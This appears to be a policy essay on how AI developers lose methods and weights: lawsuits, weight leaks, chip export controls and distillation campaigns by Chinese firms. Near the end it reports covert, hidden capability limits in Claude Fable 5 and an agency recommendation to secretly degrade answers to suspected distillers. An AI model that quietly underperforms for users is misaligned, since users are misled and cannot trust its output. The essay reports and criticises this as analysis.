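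The following month xAI sued OpenAI as well. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again, then dismissed it permanently in June. According to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, xAI had not adequately alleged a connection between OpenAI and what xAI's former employees were accused of taking. The ruling leaves open whether any secrets left xAI, but it suggests that a company that loses secrets through departing staff may struggle to hold their new employer responsible.

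In a similar dispute, Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July 2026, and OpenAI countersued on 27 November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* reports OpenAI's claim that Apple learned about an unreleased device by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI. The dispute is about consumer devices, not AI methods, but it gives an idea of how many people move between companies, as OpenAI said that 400 Apple employees had joined it.

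Lawsuits like these tend to concern people who allegedly copied files, because copying leaves evidence. Former employees also remember which methods worked, and a company can't undo that by demanding its documents back. The public record therefore probably understates how much knowledge departing staff take with them.

### How rivals matched o1

Rivals can also catch up without a theft or a new hire, because releasing a product reveals that its method works. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing the details of its training. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released previews of their own reasoning models in November, and Google followed in December. DeepSeek released the full version, R1, in January 2025, with its weights and a paper on the method. Anthropic's first reasoning model came out in February.

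DeepSeek's paper described an approach similar to the one OpenAI had demonstrated, as Brundage points out. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to get its model to produce longer and more useful chains of reasoning. The general method had been secret, but it was public within five months of o1's release.

Epoch AI compares this pattern to the four-minute mile. Once one developer succeeds, others know the goal is achievable and put more effort into it. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as an earlier example. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

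Secrecy seems to have worked better before o1 came out. News reports about the project, under the code names Q* and Strawberry, began in November 2023, but no rival released a comparable model in the next ten months. A rumour that a competitor is working on reasoning does not reliably show whether the method works or how much compute to devote to it. Once o1 was released, rivals could test the results and study how the model behaved. Some may also have learned from former OpenAI staff or trained their own models on o1's outputs.

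In RAND's terms, the basic idea of a reasoning model is easy to observe, so much of its secrecy ends when the product goes on sale. A thief would have gained most by stealing the method in the months before September 2024. Stealing it afterward would have saved a capable rival a few months at most, although training details that users couldn't observe may have stayed valuable for longer. The owner of such a method can keep it secret longer by delaying the release, but that also delays the revenue.

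### Known leaks of weights

The public record of stolen or leaked weights is much shorter, and the best-known cases are several years old. In October 2022 NovelAI, a company that sells AI tools for writing and making images, said someone had broken into its code repositories. Copies of its image models and source code soon spread through file-sharing networks. The models were small enough to run on a good home computer, so people who downloaded them could use them immediately.

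The weights of Meta's LLaMA language models leaked in March 2023. Meta had offered them to researchers who applied for access, and about a week after the announcement someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. An office connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer that in about three hours.

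In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

Meta and Mistral had already given copies of their weights to people outside the company when the weights leaked, and NovelAI lost its models through a breach of its repositories. These cases are good evidence that weights leak when developers share the file or store it carelessly. But none of the leaks required an attack on a heavily defended data centre, so they are a weak test of the stronger protection that Brundage proposes.

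They also came to light because somebody published the files. A government or company that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the victim might too. Brundage warns that the public may never hear about some hacks of AI companies.

A thief who used a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about could go unnoticed by the victim for a long time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND study, which found that an average of 6.9 years passed between an attacker's discovery of such a flaw and its public disclosure by someone else.

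A short list of known thefts proves little about how many have occurred, because its significance depends almost entirely on the share of thefts that become public, which nobody knows. Suppose the public learns of one covert theft in ten, and that each theft is equally likely to come to light. If ten thefts had taken place, there would still be a 35 per cent chance that the public knew of none (0.9¹⁰) and a 74 per cent chance that it knew of at most one. If half of all thefts became public, the chance that it knew of none of the ten would be about 0.1 per cent.

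If thefts really are rare, it may be because rivals have other options rather than because security is good. They can download open-weight models, hire people from the leading companies and learn from the outputs of models they can't copy, so some may have decided that stealing weights wasn't worth the risk. That could change if the best models pulled further ahead of the open ones, or if developers stopped selling access to them.

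The record is more useful as evidence about the open use of stolen models. When the Mistral model appeared under another name, users soon noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's own products. A company that sold a stolen frontier model to the public would run a similar risk, because millions of customers and the original developer could recognize it. The risk would be much lower for a government that ran the model privately or a company that used it only for research.

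## How far control of chips limits what a thief can do

A thief who runs a stolen model in private avoids customers who might recognise it, but still needs chips. Governments can count chips, block their sale and often find the buildings that house them, none of which works well for a file or an idea. How much this limits the thief depends on how many chips the thief needs, and running a few copies of a model doesn't take many.

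### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the case for governing AI through its hardware. Brundage was one of the paper's 19 authors, and the remark in his later essay that hardware is "relatively governable" summarises its argument. The paper rates chips, algorithms and trained models on four properties:

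| Property | Chips | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability: can outsiders find it? | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability: can the owner keep others from using it? | High | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability: can anyone measure how much there is? | High | Medium | Low |
| Concentration: do only a few organisations supply it? | High | Medium | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, but the reasons for them are mostly physical. A data centre for training large models can cover several football fields and needs heavy power and cooling equipment, so it is hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect an unwanted user, and two customers can't use the same capacity at once. Hackers may break in and use someone else's chips for a while, but the owner can expel them once they are noticed. The owner of a stolen file can't cut off the thief's access, because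 the thief has a complete copy.

In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

Governments can intervene in the chip supply chain at a small number of points. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced, and Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres. Design has since become less concentrated. Anthropic runs its models on chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Google's chips account for the largest part of its future orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). But manufacturing is still concentrated, as TSMC has manufactured chips for all four designers.

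Sastry and colleagues note that satellite pictures can help find a data centre but can't show which models it runs. Learning this would require the owner to monitor the work and report on it, which raises privacy problems. Controlling chips therefore mainly limits how much computing someone can do, and is much less useful for identifying a stolen model in use.

### How many chips a stolen model needs

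For a model to run at a useful speed, its weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes. The model fits on one server, with 128 gigabytes left for the text it is processing.

The number of chips needed to run a model depends on the model's size and the precision of each weight. Storing weights less precisely saves memory but usually lowers quality somewhat.

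| Model | Memory for the weights | H200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights at half a byte | 500 gigabytes | 4 |
| 1 trillion weights at one byte | 1,000 gigabytes | 8 |
| 1 trillion weights at two bytes | 2,000 gigabytes | 15 |
| 5 trillion weights at one byte | 5,000 gigabytes | 36 |

A thief could rent these chips instead of buying them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for a broadly similar chip, so an eight-chip server would cost between $105,000 and $210,000 a year. Rental prices have since risen by about 30 per cent, but the cost is still well within the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for an operation by a criminal syndicate.

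Running a million copies of the one-byte model, however, would take eight million chips. That is about half of all the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at roughly 16 million H100s. Analysts use the H100, an earlier Nvidia chip with less memory than the H200 but about the same speed, as a unit of computing power. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, enough for some 218,000 copies if it had used them for nothing else. A company doesn't need a copy for each customer, because one copy can answer many people at once, but it still needs more chips as its traffic grows.

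Chip controls mainly constrain thieves who want to use a stolen model on a large scale. A company selling the model to millions of people would need many chips, as would a state automating a large part of its research. A small group that wanted help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon might need only one server. Sastry and colleagues point out that the harm can be far out of proportion to the computing used, because a single copy could design a pathogen or computer virus that then spreads by itself. They also recommend excluding small-scale computing from controls, partly to protect privacy, which would leave the small group's server unmonitored.

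After a theft, the original developer may still be able to run far more copies of the model than the thief. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) suggests that organisations with more chips could use them for defence, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them. This would help less where attack is much easier than defence. The paper gives biology as a likely example, since even a very capable model might not quickly find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one had designed.

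### What AI chips are used for

One premise of Brundage's argument is that most computing hardware runs models rather than training them. Recent figures for two leading developers don't support this, at least if "running models" means serving customers.

| Developer and period | Serving users | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 40% | About 60% |
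| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% for paying customers and 7% for free users | At least 66% |

The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which adds that research took a larger share in 2024. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI relies on press reports of $4.1 billion spent on research computing and $2.7 billion on serving customers. The 2026 figures are Tom's Hardware's estimates from the company's filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier, yet the share of its computing bill spent on serving paying customers fell from at most 44 per cent. This may be partly because it had too few chips to meet customer demand.

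Only a small part of spending on research computing goes to the training runs that produce finished models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute roughly $500 million of that to the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. Final runs took an estimated 12 per cent of spending on research computing at Z.ai (Zhipu AI) and 23 per cent at MiniMax. They probably account for a somewhat larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle for more of the time.

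Most AI chips may well be running some model at any given moment, if every kind of use counts. "Internal use" at Anthropic includes its own staff running Claude. Generating training data also means running a model, as does much of reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce answers before they can be rewarded. But in many cases the model is not one that a spy would steal. Outside the leading companies, a lot of hardware runs open-weight models or models that select posts and advertisements for social media. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

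The size of the experimental budget is another reason not to give protecting methods a low priority, because experimental results are algorithmic secrets too. A rival who knew exactly what had worked for OpenAI in 2024 could in principle have avoided spending most of the $4.5 billion that didn't go on final runs. Denain and Wu look for signs that companies behind the frontier already save money this way. If they do, final training should take up a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not, and without one expensive family of video models, MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 per cent, close to OpenAI's 10. A comparison of only three companies is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that ordinary leaks have spared followers much of the experimenting, though a thief with the full experimental records might avoid more of it.

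Brundage's conclusion can hold without the premise. As AI agents take on more research, a company uses more of its research chips' time to run its best model. A rival would then want the weights for its own research as well as to serve customers.

### US export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By the autumn of 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever it wanted to use them. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes these rules and the large change to them that November.

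The earlier rules covered the chips themselves but not renting them, so a Chinese company could pay a data centre in Malaysia to use chips that it could not legally import. The Commerce Department's new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, or group of linked data centres, that will provide large amounts of computing to companies from the embargoed countries. Officials will judge applications case by case, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

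The rule also extends licensing to all advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. The rule makes an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Another exception covers the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

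The threshold for renting is about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That many H200s could hold 93 copies of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, so the rule would do little to stop someone from running a stolen model on a modest scale. It would limit training much more. If 750 chips ran at 15 to 35 per cent of their top speed, the range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, they would need six to 14 months to do as many calculations as went into DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI's guess is that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many, which would keep the same chips busy for five to 11 years.

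Splitting the work between unconnected data centres might keep each one under the threshold. This would suit someone running stolen weights, because each server can run its own copy independently. It would be far less useful for a large training run, where thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly.

American policy has also moved toward allowing more chip sales to China. The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that the head of the bureau that administers export controls had been pressing staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. The H200 is the chip in the memory example, and every eight that reach China could run another copy of a stolen model of the size in that example.

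### Smuggling, renting and China's own chips

Chinese developers can also rent computing power from abroad. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that this could make up a quarter of China's total computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If that is right, the November rule applies to a large part of China's supply. Its effect will depend on how many licences officials grant and whether data centres can find out who controls their customers.

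Smuggling is harder to measure. The best-known current case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department has been criticized for not adding Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, and House Democrats want to see the investigation's records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Such disclosures would use the properties that Sastry and colleagues describe, since an inspector can count chips and a power company can measure a building's electricity use.

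Singh reports a November social media post in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said his research showed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. The companies could have used smuggled chips or rented them abroad, and renting could be legal before the new rule.

China also makes its own AI chips, but far too few to match American supply. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less computation for the same power.

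Even 7 per cent is a lot for someone who already has the weights. SpaceX's AI division was planning to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s. If it has done so, Horinger has the equivalent of nearly 100,000 H100s, or the computing power of about 12,000 of the eight-chip servers in the example. A state with one such site could run thousands of copies of a stolen model but would still lack the hardware to train the model's successor as fast as the leaders.

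In March 2025, Brundage thought the leading American companies were further ahead of DeepSeek than many people realised, largely because of compute, but that this could change quickly if China directed more of its chips to one national champion. Export controls limit a country's total supply of chips, but they can't stop its government from concentrating that supply on one project. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of the controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. It is much less certain about the years after that.

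### The withdrawn control on weights

For a short time the United States planned to control exports of weights as well as chips. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule let close allies buy advanced chips fairly freely, capped sales to most other countries, and barred almost all sales to countries under arms embargoes. It also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, but exempted open-weight models.

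The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it, including its control on weights.

An export control of this kind restricts where a model's owner may send the weights. It would have had little direct effect on a thief, who breaks the law in any case. Sastry and colleagues had warned in 2024 that restrictions on information may burden people who obey the law without deterring anyone else. The control could have helped indirectly, because a licence requirement would have given the government a say over how many foreign data centres held copies of the weights. Companies have a reason to keep copies abroad, since this lets them serve customers there quickly, but each extra site is another place to attack.

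### Better methods make each chip go further

Any limit on chips weakens as methods improve. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars in training. The price of hardware determines how many calculations the money buys, *f*ₕ(*i*), and the quality of the algorithms determines the performance that results:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

An export control affects *f*ₕ by making each calculation more expensive or harder to get. A stolen method improves *f*ₐ. Since performance depends on both, a leak can undo part or all of what the control achieves. If export controls had raised Chinese developers' compute costs threefold, as Aschenbrenner guessed, leaked methods that made training three times as efficient would cancel out the increase.

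Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because hardware got cheaper and algorithms improved. The "performance effect" is that the same money buys a better model. This lets large investors stay ahead even as others reach the performance those investors had earlier.

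If chip controls are meant to keep a rival behind the leader, shared progress does little to undermine them, because both sides improve. If they are meant to keep a particular ability out of someone's hands, the access effect makes them less effective over time. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a modest test score fell nearly 8,000-fold in about two years when they included small developers along with the main ones. No practical limit on chips could offset a drop that large, although abilities at the frontier still took enormous amounts of compute.

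Suppose chip controls hold a rival to a tenth of the compute it would need to train a model with some dangerous ability, and its supply does not grow. If its methods become three times as efficient each year, that compute will be enough after about 2.1 years. If it also steals methods that immediately triple its efficiency, the wait falls to 1.1 years, so the theft removes about half of the delay that the controls provided. If its methods improved only 1.6-fold a year, the same theft would cut the wait from 4.9 years to 2.6.

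This calculation overstates the harm when other researchers would soon have published the same method. If they would have published it six months later, the theft saves the rival only six months.

New methods used to reach everyone through publication. Pilz and colleagues observe that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They conclude that advances at the leading companies now reach others only through leaks or independent discovery. Companies adopted this secrecy largely for commercial reasons, but it also helps export controls by slowing the spread of methods that would let a rival do more with the same chips.

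### DeepSeek as a test of chip controls

People often cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as evidence that good methods can defeat chip controls. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the first export controls. The H800 has the same top speed as the H100 but slower connections between chips, which DeepSeek's engineers found ways to work around. R1, built on V3, then came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests with far less training compute.

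The DeepSeek case is a test of the 2022 controls, which were weaker than those of late 2026. American rules allowed the sale of H800s until October 2023. A cluster of 2,048 H800s is 2.7 times the November 2026 threshold, so supplying the same computing power to DeepSeek through a foreign data centre would now require a licence.

It is also unclear how far ahead DeepSeek's methods were. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the company used compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, a lower figure than for several American companies with more chips. Their data exclude reasoning models, including R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. Still, the estimate suggests that V3 owed more to a respectable supply of chips, and less to unusual efficiency, than popular accounts implied.

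If DePue is right about the Blackwell chips, DeepSeek later went to some trouble to use the best hardware, even though the company had supposedly made that hardware unnecessary. Brundage argued in 2025 that a cheap R1 did not make expensive weights pointless, because DeepSeek would eventually train models costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and American companies would be further ahead by then if the export controls stayed in place.

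Chip controls did not keep DeepSeek, a capable company, from building a strong model, but they probably made it more expensive to build and limited how widely the company could offer it. DeepSeek's record is therefore better evidence that methods and chips can partly replace each other than that chip controls fail.

### How leaked methods and chip controls affect each other

Brundage treats control of chips as a reason to worry less about leaked methods, because a rival can't use the methods without hardware. But leaked methods also reduce the amount of hardware a rival needs, so a government that relies on chip controls has an interest in keeping at least the most efficient methods secret. If it relaxes the controls, or if rivals get around them by smuggling or renting chips, each stolen method becomes more useful because the thief has more chips to use it on.

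The conflict with Brundage's position is limited because most methods save little compute. As earlier sections showed, typical improvements to training are worth less than a factor of two, and they overlap. Stealing a few of these would barely reduce the disadvantage of a rival with a tenth of the chips, but stealing a method on the scale of reasoning training would reduce it a great deal for as long as the method stayed secret from everyone else.

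Chip controls limit the use of stolen weights in a similar way, and methods for compressing the weights directly affect that limit. Suppose a developer finds a way to store each weight in half a byte with no noticeable loss of quality. The trillion-weight model then fits on four chips instead of eight, and a thief with 750 chips can run 187 copies instead of 93. For a thief who has the weights but few chips, learning this secret helps as much as doubling the number of chips.

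## Copying a model without taking its weights

A company that can't steal a model's weights can often still pay to use the model, save the answers and train its own model on them. AI researchers call this distillation. It requires no break-in or insider, so rivals could copy much of what a model can do even if its developer keeps the weights secure.

### How distillation works

Distillation involves a stronger model, the "teacher", and a "student" that learns from it. When the teacher belongs to another company, the work has four main steps:

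1. The student's developer gathers prompts in the areas it wants to improve, such as programming or mathematics.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher displays.
3. It discards wrong or badly written answers. A computer can do much of the checking for mathematics and code.
4. It trains the student to produce the same text.

In the last step, the student sees a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and gives each possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student's weights so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more likely. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training tries to minimise

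loss = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the student's probability. A token that the student thought 90 per cent likely adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that it thought 1 per cent likely adds 4.6.

The original distillation method, from 2015, gave the student more to learn from by training it to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that API customers can't do this because the developer doesn't give them the information it requires. Someone with stolen weights could, and could also send the model as many prompts as their chips allowed without risking a ban.

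A teacher model can also write practice tasks for the student model or grade its answers. Lambert says most distillation is fairly mundane work like this, with a strong model cleaning up and improving existing data. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

### What the student learns

DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Along with R1, DeepSeek released smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. Several were versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, on MATH, an easier set of problems, and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

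| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within ten points of R1 on every test, with only about a twentieth as many weights. The smallest did well on MATH but lost most of R1's ability on AIME, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Judging by MATH alone would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability carried over.

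The choice of test also changes how much compute distillation seems to save. Epoch AI found that distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, but at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Evidence from wider sets of tests is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. OpenAI's "mini" models come close to their teachers in some comparisons, with human voters preferring GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 per cent of the time, but they are often worse at recalling facts. In April 2026 Epoch AI tentatively judged that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not by enough to make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute.

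Reinforcement learning is one reason for the shortfall. The student has to learn from its own attempts at tasks, which the teacher's answers can't replace, and Lambert notes that producing those attempts takes most of the compute. Researchers have also often found that imitating a particular teacher unexpectedly makes a student worse.

None of this prevents a student model from surpassing its teacher if its developer adds enough good data and training of its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models. But Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus.

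The teacher's safeguards, however, do not carry over to the student model, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company's experiments also suggest that a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either, because better general reasoning helps with almost every task.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

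On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to a US congressional committee accusing DeepSeek of free-riding on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies used services that resell access. It traced the accounts through their IP addresses and other technical records. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

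By September, Anthropic was reporting campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It gave these counts:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
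| Xiaomi | | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |

The seventh company, SenseTime, had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude while the customers believed they were using Kimi or DeepSeek models.

Lambert thought the February figure for DeepSeek was too small to matter. He estimated that the other two companies had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but doubted that distillation was crucial to their success. Later counts are much larger. DeepSeek's traffic in two weeks of July was about 80 times the total Anthropic reported in February.

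Anthropic alleges that some of the copying also captured reasoning that American developers meant to keep hidden, but a researcher who studied the question told The Stack in August that there was "no proof".

The US government joined the dispute on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. At least one detail is wrong. The models they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

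China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in evidence or law. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide and accused Washington of double standards, because American developers also distil Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Broadband Breakfast published as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

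The charge of double standards has some support. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But Moonshot had published that model's weights for anyone to use, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

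Public evidence shows how much data these companies collected more clearly than how much they gained from it. Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the accused companies could do. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development therefore goes further than both the evidence they published and Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving.

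### What developers can do, and the cost to users

Developers have four main defences:

- They can check accounts. Anthropic requires some users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from a country it doesn't serve.
- They can look for patterns across accounts. A single request for data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of similar ones from hundreds of coordinated accounts do not.
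- They can hide the model's reasoning or show only a summary, which makes the saved text less useful for training.
- They can restrict the model to selected customers or keep it for internal use. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview models by September.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that the company's newest measures cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic called this early evidence, and it can't count copying it fails to detect.

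Even a 99 per cent cut in the tokens a distiller can collect may leave it with plenty of data. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the low end of Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 1.5 trillion tokens. One per cent of that is 15 billion, and according to Epoch AI, about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. Copying the broader abilities of a 2026 model probably takes more, but the comparison suggests strong defences would slow a well-funded distiller rather than stop it.

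Distillers who are blocked from copying one model can switch to another. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Companies can also buy saved conversations from services with legitimate users, and the original developer can do little to stop them. Lambert thinks distillation is nearly impossible to prevent fully while companies sell API access, and that no leading developer will stop selling it soon.

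The defences cost the developer money and inconvenience its customers. Anthropic has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, and it now caps persistent abusers' usage and bills them for blocked requests. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent, which could still mean wrongly blocking up to a thousand of every million legitimate requests. Customers who can't see a model's reasoning also find it harder to work out why it made a mistake.

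Hidden restrictions have caused the most anger. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, users could see its safeguards against distillation, but a separate set, which users could not see, weakened the model's help with advanced AI development. Anthropic said in the model's documentation, quoted in Willison (2026), that this would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

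*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers called the policy "secret sabotage", and that Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new safeguards. The NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A customer flagged by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why, as some Fable users did.

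### How far open-weight models trail

Most of the accused companies publish the weights of at least some models, so people who couldn't run a distillation campaign themselves can download the results. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten that score five months earlier.

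Another 2026 analysis, covering 17 benchmarks, found a longer delay between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. The delay was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, close to Epoch AI's figure, and eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions.

The difference probably arises because developers tune their models to well-known tests or accidentally train on the questions, and makers of open models do this more. Private questions are harder to prepare for. But some of the difference may come from how researchers run the tests. To keep private questions from a model's developer, they often run open models through other hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse. The figure from private tests is probably the better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work, but it may be somewhat too high.

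Kimi K3, Moonshot's most powerful open-weight model, illustrates how close open models get to the leading proprietary ones. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot says K3 trails the top Anthropic and OpenAI models overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. The gap is hard to measure because these are the company's own comparisons and OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models.

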